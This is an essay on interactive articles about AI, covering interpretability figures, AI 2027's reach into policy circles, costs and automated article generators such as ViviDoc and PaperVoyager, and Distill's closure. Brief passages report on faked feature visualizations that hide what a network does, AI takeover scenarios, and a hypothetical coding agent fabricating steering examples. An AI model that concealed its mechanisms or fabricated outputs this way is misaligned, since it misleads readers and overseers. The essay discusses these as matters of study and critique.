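The same figures that help readers check a claim can make a weak claim more convincing. The early evidence comes mostly from image networks and the generated pictures that *Distill* made popular. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski and colleagues asked people which of two photographs would strongly activate part of a network. Generated pictures for that part helped people answer correctly 82% of the time, but the simpler method of showing them real photographs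 that activated it helped more, at 92%.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) set a harder task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different region covered, and judged which copy would still strongly activate the unit. Over 12,000 trials with 323 online participants, people who saw generated pictures were right about two-thirds of the time. People without reference pictures were right about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Real photographs helped about as much as generated pictures. The generated pictures improved accuracy by seven or eight points, a small gain for pictures that appear to show exactly what a unit detects.

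Geirhos and colleagues showed in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023) that such pictures can be faked. They modified networks so that the pictures showed whatever the researchers wanted, while the networks processed normal photographs as before. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but it matters for alignment because someone might want to hide what a model does.

Experts can also misunderstand explanations of a model's predictions. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists used two common tools that produce such explanations, partly through a survey of 197 people. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the displays showed.

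These results are old, but tests of newer methods have found related problems. In Anthropic's 2026 experiment with lookalike features, an AI judge that saw only the strongest examples did barely better than chance. The experiment doesn't show how often human readers of ordinary feature pages make errors.

A feature may also depend on the particular autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one large example, two autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. A reader could inspect hundreds of random activations of a feature, find that its label fits them all, and still not know whether the feature would appear in a second training run.

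The main concern with attribution graphs is the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues report that it gives the same output as the original model in about half of cases. The error nodes in each graph make up the difference, so the mismatch doesn't mean that half of the graphs are wrong.

Each attribution graph is deliberately restricted to one prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid *interference weights*, which are connections that arise when a model squeezes many features into limited space. These connections make it hard to read a general mechanism from the model's weights.

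### What should an interactive figure show?

Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. This means that a test could prove the claim wrong, that the same mechanism appears in repeated runs and under small changes, and that the claim correctly predicts behaviour nobody has tested yet. They rate four common families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. They give sparse autoencoders a "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction and a fail on reproducibility. These ratings are judgements from a position paper, not experimental results, but the tests of sparse autoencoders above give some reason to agree with the reproducibility rating.

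Interactivity doesn't guarantee that readers can find errors, because even a figure with many adjustable settings can illustrate a claim too vague to be wrong. For example, the feature label "related to Paris" could fit almost any French text. The label "activates on mentions of the city of Paris, but not on other French cities or people called Paris" is much easier to test.

To let readers test that second label, a figure would need to:

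- draw random activations, including weak ones, from several named datasets, and show how many contradict the label;
- accept new sentences, so that readers can look for mentions of Paris that fail to activate the feature;
- report whether autoencoders trained with other random starting values found a similar feature.

If the author claims that the feature causes the model to say "Paris", readers also need to change the feature and see the result on prompts that the author didn't use. Ideally, the author would publish a prediction first. A good example to follow is the test in which Anthropic replaced Texas with California in the Dallas prompt, because "Sacramento" is a specific answer that could easily have failed to appear. Neuronpedia lets readers run such tests on open models. For a closed model like Claude, the company could at least publish results on a random set of prompts, including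 all the failures.

Some tools for finding errors already exist. Neuronpedia's 2026 updates list SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with 16,000 artificial features whose true meanings are known in advance, so researchers can measure how often a method recovers the right ones. An article could use such a benchmark to show readers how often its method is wrong when the answer is known, before presenting results from a real model. The updates also list an early-stage tool for replicating interpretability papers.

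Finally, when other people reuse a figure, the limits of its claim need to stay with it. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) examines whether an interpretation's original boundaries, and the conditions for downgrading it, still constrain what people claim once it appears on a platform or in another paper. Feature labels are especially easy to separate from their evidence because they are only a few words long. An embedded feature page could show the label's failure rate, the datasets behind it and the date of the last test. When someone finds a counterexample, the page could update in every article that uses it.

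## Do interactive articles reach policymakers and the public?

Interactive articles about AI can reach a large public, and one has probably reached a vice president of the United States, but there is no good public evidence that any of them has changed a government's decision. People who retell the story tend to count page visits as readers and to treat having a reader in high office as influence. Hardly anyone has tested whether readers understood what they read.

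### Four works for the public

Google's PAIR group launched its AI Explorables in May 2020. Pearce (2020) explains in *Go hands-on with interactive AI visualizations* that they are for people who haven't studied AI but need to ask critical questions about it. In *Measuring Fairness*, readers adjust a model that diagnoses a disease and try to make it fairer. *Hidden Bias* looks at a system that predicts lower grades for women because of the data it learned from, and shows that hiding gender from it doesn't always help. Zhao and colleagues describe *Datasets Have Worldviews*, in which readers change how a dataset defines its categories and see how this affects the AI's classifications.

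Google PAIR's *Big ideas in machine learning, simply explained* lists 15 of these essays and describes the series as ongoing. The essay at the top of the list, *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* by Hussein, Raval and colleagues, came out in October 2025. The page gives no audience figures. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, reported on the first two essays, which shows that at least one official body noticed them, but not that anyone used them in policy. The series has the best evidence on reader understanding, because the experiment that compared interactive tutorials with PDFs used four of its essays.

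*AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* is a long illustrated guide by Nicky Case, a designer known for interactive explanations, and Hack Club, a community of teenage programmers. The first part appeared in May 2024 and the final part in December 2025. The guide relies more on comics and jokes than on simulations. The buttons mentioned in its introduction open a table of contents or change the page's style, but they aren't part of the argument.

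FlowingData's *Readable and informative AI safety guide* (2024) recommended Case's work to people interested in data visualisation. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *AI Safety for Fleshy Humans* questioned its simplified history, in which AI switches from logic to intuition in 2000. The commenter would have chosen 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Some people have clearly read the guide closely, but there seem to be no public figures for how many, and no sign that officials use it.

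AI Digest has the most explicit policy aim of the four. Sage, the charity that makes it, wants policymakers and the public to be well informed, and thinks reading reports is no substitute for trying out AI systems. According to a software directory, visitors can explore examples of AI agents sending emails or shopping online, and take quizzes on what AI can do. AI Digest doesn't report how many people visit or whether any are policymakers. Sage is still active, though its emphasis may have shifted. An older biography of its co-founder Eli Lifland describes Sage as building interactive explainers, while a recent one mentions only the AI Village, a site where people can watch AI agents at work.

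The fourth work, *AI 2027*, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. As readers scroll, a dashboard beside the text updates its statistics to match the date in the story. Readers can also open extra sections and choose between an ending in which the race continues and one in which the leading company slows down. They can't change a number to see how the outcome would differ, so *AI 2027* is interactive but not explorable.

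### A million visitors

A few weeks after the launch, the AI Futures Project reported in a blog post about the reactions that almost a million people had visited the site. Another 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. The group's later funding page also lists about a million unique visitors. The numbers are self-reported, but there is no particular reason to doubt them.

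Claims about the size of *AI 2027*'s audience have since grown. In 2026, Rodriguez and Cox introduced a podcast episode by describing it as "read by millions". The audience may have grown by then, but not all visitors necessarily read the article. Many of the visitors whom Conlen and his colleagues logged left quickly, and *AI 2027* is long. Nobody appears to have tested what its readers understood.

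Some people engaged seriously with *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project offered $100 for any error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario, according to its *About Us* page. One reader, Yitzi, wrote a timeline in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay AI into the next decade. The Brussels think tank CFG, which writes its own scenarios, also gathered informal feedback by contacting other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. A website could plausibly influence policy indirectly in this way, but the influence is hard to trace any further.

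### Did J. D. Vance read it?

Interactive articles probably do reach policymakers and the public. On 15 May 2025, the *New York Times* published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), a podcast in which the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo. Douthat's interview with Vice President J. D. Vance came out on 21 May, the date of the RealClearReligion page that links to it (*JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, 2025). After listing some worries about AI, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He added that he hadn't listened to the podcast.

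Vance didn't name *AI 2027* in that exchange. Kokotajlo had been Douthat's guest six days earlier, so Vance was very likely referring to it, but this is still an inference. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* says Vance "appeared to reference" it, while Axios' *First look* (2026) states as fact that he read it. How much of it he read, or when, isn't known.

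Vance's next answer is better evidence of whether *AI 2027* persuaded him. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, found this better than expected and read it as openness to a pause that China joined. The answer could also come from someone who read *AI 2027* mainly as a story about beating China, since the race between the two countries drives much of the plot.

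Vance didn't sound convinced by the scenario when he talked about jobs. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" and compared AI to cash machines, which he said had left the economy with more bank tellers. *AI 2027* predicts that the jump to superintelligence will take about a year. Vance may have understood this forecast and disagreed with it, but either way the interview doesn't show a change in policy.

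Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI forecasts, claims a much larger effect. He writes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States has built its national policy around the idea that human-level AI is imminent, and that many of *AI 2027*'s talking points have resonated in Washington. He cites no law, order or memo that can be traced to *AI 2027*. He does report that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was annoyed when Kokotajlo moved his forecast to a later date, which suggests that people in the White House were following the scenario. Krishnan's annoyance also suggests that putting a year in the title is risky, since officials may discount the whole argument when the date slips, even if the authors had always said they were uncertain.

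By July 2026, Kokotajlo didn't sound confident of persuading his audience. When his group published a sequel that recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, he told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even if "your audience is probably not going to listen".

### Did the interactive parts matter?

Several things besides the dashboard could each explain the million visits to *AI 2027*. Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging, and the AI Futures Project credits him with "the fun parts". Kokotajlo was known for an earlier forecast that had held up well, and his departure from OpenAI had made news. The team appeared on podcasts as different as the *New York Times*'s *Hard Fork*, *Lawfare* and Glenn Beck's show, all within a few weeks.

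A static essay has also reached people close to power. Mowshowitz notes that Ivanka Trump read *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the race to superintelligence with no interactive models. Vance called Kokotajlo's work a "paper", which might be just a figure of speech or might mean he read a printout. Either way, his remark isn't evidence that the dashboard was the reason the work reached him.

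Marcus thinks that the White House gets its ideas about AI from podcasts, and complains that the hosts didn't let him reply to *AI 2027* on their shows. Vance doesn't fit this theory well, because he says he read the text and skipped the podcast, though the podcast may be why the subject came up at all. The interactive site may have helped more modestly, by making the scenario look like a serious project and giving journalists something to link to. Its makers could have tested this by showing some visitors a plain page, but they don't seem to have done so.

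### What would an official use?

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit*, governments working on AI policy need to assess their existing policies, choose priorities and find concrete examples from comparable countries. The OECD considers many existing tools too general to guide implementation, too much work to complete, or badly suited to a particular country. Officials also struggle to find trustworthy information quickly among a growing number of documents.

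The OECD's interactive platform is closer to a dashboard than to an article. The four public works start from something their authors want to explain, which is reasonable for the public but less useful to a policymaker with a meeting in an hour. A short brief with a recommendation would probably suit the policymaker better, and a colleague who could answer questions might be better still.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a similar doubt about the sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project describes as a recommendation to US policymakers. The commenter wondered whom such scenarios are for, saying that politicians neither know nor care about ideas like acausal trade (roughly, cooperation between agents who can't communicate). The AI Futures Project also says in its announcement that the site works significantly better on a normal computer than on a phone, which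 could put off people who read on their phones between appointments.

Mowshowitz quotes a good reply from the writer Patrick McKenzie, who argues that senior politicians and their staff will get their information from somewhere, so the realistic alternative to a careful essay may be a television pundit. An article can be worth writing even if it doesn't suit every official, because one adviser who reads it properly can brief the others.

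The AI Futures Project also runs a tabletop exercise that is much more interactive than its websites, because the players' decisions change what happens. Between 8 and 14 people spend four hours playing out the development of superintelligence, starting from a point in the scenario where an American company has automated coding and China has stolen the system. The AI doesn't always follow human intentions, and a few games have ended in a world war.

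Congressional staffers, journalists and researchers from the leading AI companies have taken part in the games. About 35 games with 8 to 14 players each gives 280 to 490 places, far fewer than a million visitors. But each participant spent an afternoon on the problem and could argue about it with other people in the room. The makers say that many participants found it helpful and that demand spread by word of mouth. Whether any staffer later gave different advice to a member of Congress is, again, not documented.

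### Who chooses the sliders?

Bret Victor's case for adjustable models applies to officials too, and trade policy is a good example because governments control it directly. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar responded to *AI 2027* by estimating that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17% or more. The AI Futures Project replied that the computation used for the largest models grows about fourfold each year, so the delay would be small. If a fixed budget buys 1.17 times less computation, the delay in years is

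log 1.17 / log 4 ≈ 0.11,

or about six weeks. With a slider for the tariff, an official could check this without knowing any logarithms.

An adjustable model can also include events that a single story has to leave out. *AI 2027* omits Yitzi's crash, Taiwan conflict and protests because its authors thought each one less likely than not. But if each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The authors accept this point and say it partly explains why their median forecast is later than the date in their story, a difference that readers who remember only the story will miss.

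The main objection is that the makers choose the model and the range of every slider. The tariff calculation assumes that computation keeps growing fourfold a year whatever the tariff is. If tariffs caused a recession and investors withdrew, the delay could be much longer, as the authors partly concede. An official who dragged the slider from 0 to 20% would see the date barely move and might conclude that tariffs don't matter, even though the model omits what could be their largest effect.

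One of the forecasts behind *AI 2027* drew this kind of criticism. The forecast extrapolates from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and allows each doubling of that length to take less time than the previous one. Peter Johnson, who criticized it on Reddit and LessWrong, found that huge changes to the starting point hardly affected the result, and that even an extremely low starting capability led to human-level AI within a few years.

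A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose that the first doubling takes 5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) months.

Twenty doublings take about 44 months. A system that starts a million times further back needs about forty doublings, but these take only 49 months in total, and no number of doublings can take more than 50. If every doubling took 5 months, the two systems would need 100 and 200 months.

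The AI Futures Project admitted that it had implemented the trend in a "quick-and-dirty" way, but replied that the trend was never meant to apply to a sloth. It had also relied more on a second forecast that was much less affected by the problem. This is a fair defence of the group's overall view, but the criticism is still a good argument for letting people change the inputs, because doing so revealed the weakness. However, Johnson knew that a forecast should change when its starting point gets a million times worse, while an official with ten minutes to spare could easily take the unchanged number as a sign that the forecast is robust.

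Some assumptions aren't numerical, and a slider can't reveal an option that the authors overlooked or left out. For example, a reader of the AI Futures Project announcement for *AI 2040* objected that the scenario never considers the US government taking over the AI companies, although politicians might have strong reasons to.

A policy audience may gain more from a choice between rival formulas than from extra sliders. In the example above, with twenty doublings to go, switching from shrinking to constant doubling times adds 56 months, while making the starting point a million times worse adds about 5. Ideally, someone who disagrees with the makers would write the second formula. The AI Futures Project already does something similar in prose, paying critics $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

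## What does an interactive article cost, and have AI tools made it cheaper?

An interactive article can easily take its authors several weeks. AI tools have made the programming much less work, but they help less with deciding what to show or checking that a simulation is right. They also don't maintain an article after its authors have moved on, and interactive figures can stop working within a few years.

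### Where the time goes

*Distill* warned its authors to expect more than 100 hours of work, or two and a half weeks full-time. Transformer Explainer took over a year of refinement. No published timesheets seem to split totals like these into writing, design and programming, so it's hard to say how much time a better programming tool would save.

Conlen says interactive articles take a lot of work partly because general-purpose programming tools are complex and there is little guidance on design. He and his co-authors compare making one to building a website, and say it can take longer than writing an academic paper. A researcher often has to do all the work that a newspaper can divide between data analysts, designers and editors. Specialised tools still leave a lot to do. Conlen designed Idyll, a language for writing interactive articles, but when he and Fred Hohman used it for a whole magazine,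 they ran into bugs and had to write their own patches.

Some of the cost comes before any programming. Anthropic's addition grid takes little code to draw, but someone had to think of using it.

Authors also have to test their figures on different browsers and phones. A label that appears when the mouse hovers over a node needs another design for touch screens, and a wide diagram may not fit on a phone.

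An interactive article can also cost money to run. Stored results are cheap to host, but if every reader's question goes to a model on a server, the author pays for the server as long as the page is up. At an assumed $2 an hour, renting one graphics processor all year costs $17,520. Transformer Explainer avoids this cost by running GPT-2 in the reader's browser, which only works for models small enough to download.

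Publishing tools can make it easier to put a finished figure into an article. In *!nteractivesPub*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked sixteen people to write about a particle simulation and a gesture-controlled game, using either their new editor or one similar to LaTeX, the typesetting system many scientists use. On a standard 100-point scale, the average workload was 51.2 with the new editor and 68.4 with the other. But participants received the simulation and the game ready-made, so the experiment measured the effort of embedding a figure, not of making one. Some of the reduction in workload may also have come from avoiding LaTeX.

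Wang and colleagues also report that readers of an interactive article found it easier to understand than readers of a PDF did (p < 0.05). That p-value seems to be a mistake, because with eight readers in each group and the averages and spreads in the paper, it should be about 0.2.

### Readers who can't see or drag the figure

Interactive figures often exclude disabled readers. Blind readers typically use software that reads a page aloud, and it can't describe a moving drawing unless the author supplies text. Other readers can't use a mouse. They can move a browser's standard slider with the arrow keys, but probably not a draggable ball that the author programmed.

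Conlen and his co-authors call this an open challenge, and suggest captions, speech and turning data into sound. An easier start is to describe in the text what happens at the important settings. In the momentum example, the author could write that without momentum, w converges when the step size is 1.9 and diverges when it is 2.1. Anyone who follows Victor's rule that the text should make sense without the interactive parts has already done much of this.

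A description covers only the settings the author picked, though, and an interactive figure is mainly meant to let readers try others. A box for typing in a number, with the result in words below it, would let blind readers do the same. This is easy to add to a simulation with two parameters, but much harder to add to an attribution graph with dozens of nodes, which even sighted readers need time to navigate.

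### How interactive articles break

A PDF from 2016 will almost certainly open today, but an interactive article from the same year may depend on a code library that nobody maintains, data on someone else's server, or a browser feature that no longer exists. Many older interactive graphics broke when browsers dropped Adobe Flash at the end of 2020.

Figures that call a company's model are especially likely to break. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut off its Codex model. Willison wrote in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that people were using Codex for all sorts of things besides programming, its intended use. Any figure that relied on Codex would have needed a new model within days, and the new model might not have behaved as the article described.

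Golden Gate Claude lasted an even shorter time. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude in which it had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Willison (2024) asked it to name a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was the name of the bridge. It is one of the most accessible demonstrations of interpretability so far. About 24 hours after the release, Willison noted that it seemed to be gone.

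Data and code can also become unusable while the article stays online. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Willison, 2023) describes an interactive OpenAI paper that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2. A reader who later tried to reuse the work reported that the data was on a Microsoft server and that the demonstration notebooks didn't work at all. The notebooks may have broken, or they may never have worked outside OpenAI.

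#### OpenAI Microscope

OpenAI Microscope, released in April 2020, was supposed to be a lasting public collection of pictures of every significant layer and neuron in eight or nine image networks (the announcement gives both numbers). Each neuron had its own link, so a researcher could claim that one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, and readers could open all three neurons and judge for themselves.

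Microscope also saved other researchers from making the pictures themselves, which could take hundreds of hours of GPU time. The Next Web's *Check out these gorgeous visualizations of popular neural networks* (2020) quotes the site's description of its main value as "providing persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparisons. According to the same description, getting everything to work smoothly was harder than one would expect.

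The announcement of Microscope still links to the site, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly whether anyone maintains it or whether it has closed. At least two of the six people credited in the announcement, Shan Carter and Chris Olah, later joined Anthropic. Most interpretability researchers have also moved to language models, so OpenAI has little reason to keep paying for the site's upkeep.

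If the site disappeared, every article that cites a neuron by its Microscope link would lose some of its evidence. The networks are public, so in principle a reader could recreate the pictures with Lucid, the open-source library behind the site. But Lucid doesn't support TensorFlow 2, the 2019 version of Google's machine learning software, so the reader would first have to get very old software running.

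### What a web archive can save

The Parametric Press, the magazine that Conlen and Hohman created with Idyll, archives each article on first publication. Readers can download the archive as a WARC (Web ARChive) file from a link at the top of the article.

To make such a file, archiving software opens the page and records each request the browser sends and the complete response. The responses include the text, the images, and the programs and data behind the figures. Years later, a playback program intercepts the browser's requests and answers them from the file, without contacting the original website. A slider that does its calculations inside the page will work if browsers can still run its code.

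The file contains only the responses to requests the browser made during the recording. If a page loads a feature's data when the reader clicks on the feature, the archiving software has to click on it too. This is manageable even for the 4,096 features in *Towards Monosemanticity*. An author could also calculate and store all the results for two sliders with 100 positions each beforehand, since there are only 10,000 combinations.

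A figure that sends the reader's own words to a live model is different. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so the number of possible ten-token prompts is

50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷.

The archive could replay answers only to prompts that someone tried during the recording, because the model that produced the answers was never part of the page.

Authors can get around this by running the model in the browser, as Transformer Explainer does, because the archive then saves the model's weights with the other files. More software can now run this way. In November 2026, Willison wrote about running all of Datasette, a Python data-publishing program that normally needs a server, in a browser. Neither approach helps with a closed model such as Claude, where the best an author can do is probably to store a large set of prompts and answers and tell readers that the figure is a recording.

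### ViviDoc

Several research groups have tried to automate the writing of interactive articles. *ViviDoc* (Tang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a topic, such as "What is Bernoulli's equation?", into a web page with text and interactive figures. The system divides the work among four *agents*, language models with separate instructions. A Planner outlines the page, a Styler offers choices of tone and appearance, an Executor writes the text and code, and an Evaluator checks that every section exists and is valid HTML.

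The Planner's outline describes each figure in four parts, which a person can edit before the system writes any code. In a figure about π, for example, the *state* is a slider for a circle's radius r from 0.5 to 5, plus the circumference 2πr, the diameter 2r and their ratio. The *render* is a drawing of the circle labeled with these numbers. The *transition* is the rule that dragging the slider updates everything, and the *constraint* is that the ratio stays at about 3.14159, which is what readers should notice.

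The researchers tested whether the outline helps by comparing the full system with a version that worked directly from the topic, both without human editing. A program operated each control and recorded whether the page changed. An AI judge rated how purposeful the controls were. The score for interaction quality was this rating multiplied by the share of working controls.

| Model | Method | Share of working controls | Interaction quality (out of 5) |
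|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Topic only | 0.85 | 3.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | With outline | 0.92 | 4.58 |
| Mistral Small | Topic only | 0.61 | 2.36 |
| Mistral Small | With outline | 0.65 | 3.24 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Topic only | 0.70 | 2.76 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | With outline | 0.73 | 3.57 |

The outline mostly improved the design of the figures. It made the controls only slightly more likely to work, and even with the best of the three models, about one control in twelve did nothing that the program could detect. In another test, two of the three rival systems scored close to zero for interaction quality. The researchers' benchmark has 101 topics, but the outline comparison seems to have covered only nine, because the AI judge's average content scores are all multiples of one-ninth.

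Twelve raters who didn't know which system had made each page also preferred ViviDoc's. They gave it 4.43 out of 5 for content and 4.33 for interaction design, compared with 2.79 and 3.55 for the best rival. In a smaller test, reported in *Demonstrating ViviDoc* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three experts rated pages on ten topics. ViviDoc's pages averaged 4.00 for interaction quality, compared with 2.40 for pages the same model had written in a single step. Neither paper tested whether people learned from the pages.

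The automatic test also doesn't check whether a figure is correct. If the program for π used the formula for a circle's area, πr², instead of the one for its circumference, the ratio would be 1.57 at r = 1 and 3.14 at r = 2, but the control would still count as working because the slider would change the numbers. The test can also fail a control that works, because it checks for changes in the page's HTML, and a program can redraw a picture without changing the HTML.

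ViviDoc already has what it needs for a better test. The constraint requires the ratio to be about 3.14159 at every radius, so the Evaluator could catch the wrong formula by moving the slider to a few positions and comparing the displayed ratio with that number.

### PaperVoyager

*PaperVoyager* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a research paper instead of a topic. The system reads the PDF, selects mechanisms a reader could usefully explore, and lists the figures it will need. It then writes each figure separately and combines them into a website. It can also make several versions of the site and have another model choose the best from screenshots.

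The researchers built a benchmark of 19 topics, from sorting algorithms to fluid simulation. For each topic, a specialist with PhD-level knowledge read the original paper and decided what readers should be able to change. Coding models drafted a reference site, then human experts debugged it and adjusted the logic until the simulation behaved as the paper described. In this project, the models sped up the programming, but people still chose what to show and checked whether it was right.

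PaperVoyager scored 84.4 out of 100 in the paper's results table, and the best single model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 57.5. The paper's text lists PaperVoyager at 80.7 and a different runner-up, Qwen-Max, at 80.2. The scores for individual topics fit the table much better, averaging 83.7 for PaperVoyager and 57.7 for Gemini. The text may be left over from an earlier draft, but the paper needs a correction before anyone relies on the size of PaperVoyager's lead.

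Departures from the specification, such as missing figures, made up 43.3% of the failures the researchers analysed. Another 35.6% were visual problems, including "coming soon" placeholders. In 14.8% of failures the model added something that wasn't in the paper or the instructions, and in 6.3% the controls got stuck.

In one failure, the specification required a comparison between two ways of training a neural network, momentum and Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight. When Gemini 3 Pro wrote the whole site in one go, it replaced Adam with a simpler method. The site still scored 84.0, one of Gemini's best results.

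The scoring method may explain why. For 60% of the score, a model checked the comments that the generating model had written in its code against a checklist. A comment describing the right figure could earn the mark even if the code didn't produce that figure. The other 40% came from operating the controls and looking for a sensible visible change, a test that a simulation with a wrong equation could easily pass.

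Both systems ran on models weaker than today's, so more of the controls would probably work now. Stronger models should also make fewer scientific mistakes, but these tests would provide little evidence of whether they do.

### Sliders for text and AI-written lessons

AI can also do the repetitive writing that some interactive articles need, such as the different versions of a theorem that a level-of-detail slider switches between. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) tested this by giving language models 98 scientific questions with answers and asking for five versions of each answer, from one for a college student to one for a senior researcher.

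Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most reliable model at increasing jargon, but it did so at every step for only 46% of the questions. It increased the amount of information at every step for 33%. Between the two most advanced levels, its jargon rose for only 55% of the questions. Length increased far more reliably, so readers who dragged the slider up would see a longer answer and might assume it was more advanced, when the model had sometimes just explained the same thing in more words.

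Google's experimental system Learn Your Way turns a textbook chapter into formats that students can switch between: short sections of text with quizzes, slides, a narrated video, an audio lesson and a mind map. These formats are interactive but not explorable.

Google Research ran the main trial itself, with the research company Bold Insight. Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2025) report the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform*. Sixty students aged 15 to 18 studied a chapter on adolescent brain development, half with Learn Your Way and half in a PDF reader. The Learn Your Way group averaged 9.2 out of 12 on a test straight afterwards, and the PDF group averaged 8.2. On a shorter test three to seven days later, the averages were 4.7 and 4.0 out of 6.

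The delayed test is a strength, because the studies of AI tutorials tested people only right after they studied. But the significance tests were one-sided, with p-values of about 0.03, and two-sided tests would give about 0.06. Learn Your Way users also studied for 40% longer, averaging 31 minutes against 22. The researchers found no significant link between study time and scores within either group, though with 30 students in each they could easily have missed one.

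Every Learn Your Way user also took quizzes with feedback, while the other group had none. Heldreth and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the quizzes from that of the new formats. The trial supports giving students an AI-written lesson with quizzes rather than a PDF alone. It doesn't show whether AI can make a good simulation, or whether a teacher's quizzes at the end of the PDF would have worked as well.

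### An attractive simulation that teaches something false

A simulation can be wrong in ways that even a careful reader wouldn't notice. Suppose that an author asks a coding agent for an animation of momentum, with a ball rolling around in a bowl and sliders for the step size α and the memory β. In Goh's version, each step updates the memory of past slopes by the rule z ← βz + λw. Another common version averages the slopes instead of adding them up:

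z ← βz + (1 − β)λw.

The agent could reasonably choose the second version. Its code would run without errors and the ball would roll smoothly, but the extra factor of 1 − β makes each step much smaller. With λ = 1 and β = 0.9, the limit on α is 3.8 in Goh's version and 38 in the averaged version.

If the reader drags α to 3.9, the ball's swings in the correct simulation soon grow by about a third at each step and it flies out of the bowl, while in the averaged simulation it settles at the bottom. If the slider stops at 5, a reader using the averaged simulation will never see the ball escape at β = 0.9, and may conclude that momentum makes training stable at any step size. The text next to the figure may give the correct limit of 3.8, but a reader who has just watched the ball settle at 3.9 will probably believe the animation.

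The author can catch this mistake by trying α = 3.7, where the ball should settle, and 3.9, where it shouldn't. This test takes a minute, but the author has to know the limit first. Asking a second AI to write the simulation independently might not help, because it could pick the averaged version too.

Few interpretability figures can be tested against such a formula. An author could instead compare the figure's numbers with the original research code's output on random inputs. For a figure about steering a model, the author should also check that the model actually generated the text. A coding agent without access to the model could make up convincing examples, and readers could not tell.

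### What is left to pay for

Because programming is only part of the work, making it faster has a limited effect on the total. Suppose that an article takes 100 hours, of which 50 go on programming, 10 on checking the figures, and 40 on everything else, such as choosing what to show and writing the text. If a coding agent makes the programming ten times faster, the total is

40 + 50/10 + 10 = 55 hours.

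Even if programming took no time, the total would still be 50. And if the author needs twice as long to check code that someone else wrote, the total goes back up to 65. These numbers are invented, but with any realistic numbers, judgement and checking would take up a larger share of the total time as AI sped up the programming.

Faster programming might also help with judgement. Authors are reluctant to throw away a figure that took a week to build, but if each one takes ten minutes, they can try several and keep the one that makes the idea clearest. That could matter more than the hours saved. It would also suit Matuschak's view that good representations come out of research, since researchers could make throwaway figures while still working on a problem.

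Upkeep is harder to avoid. At four hours a year, ten years of repairs would add 40 hours of work, nearly as much as the agent saved. Coding agents can probably do many of these repairs, such as replacing a dead library. But someone has to notice that a figure has broken, check that the repaired version gives the same results, and have permission to change the page.

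## Why did Distill and similar venues stop?

*Distill* stopped because its volunteer editors had burnt out and no longer believed it needed to be a journal. On 2 July 2021 they announced a one-year hiatus that they might extend indefinitely, and they never resumed. The Parametric Press, a magazine of interactive articles, published two issues and then stopped, apparently without giving a reason. Two other venues have lasted longer, one by paying its staff and the other by taking on much less work.

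Chris Olah and three colleagues drafted the notice announcing *Distill*'s hiatus. Papers already under review could still go ahead, and two articles on graph neural networks came out afterward. The editors suggested that other authors publish their articles themselves or send them to VISxAI, a yearly workshop.

### A theory that failed

*Distill*'s editors had expected that a journal's name would earn interactive articles academic credit, and that more researchers would then make them. By 2021 they thought they had been wrong on both points. In their experience, more liberal institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and more conservative ones weren't impressed by publication in *Distill*. They also decided that the main obstacles were the effort involved and the rare combination of scientific and design skills, rather than the lack of a venue.

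They gave no figures for either claim, and *Distill* was a weak test of the first. By Kent Anderson's count, most of its early authors worked for Google, and people working in industry don't need tenure. Four years was also a short test, since a doctoral student who published in *Distill* in 2017 might not have applied for a permanent academic job by 2021.

The two claims are also related. A hundred hours is a lot to spend on something that a hiring committee will ignore, but perhaps not on something that counts as much as a conference paper. Effort may have been such an obstacle partly because authors didn't get credit for it.

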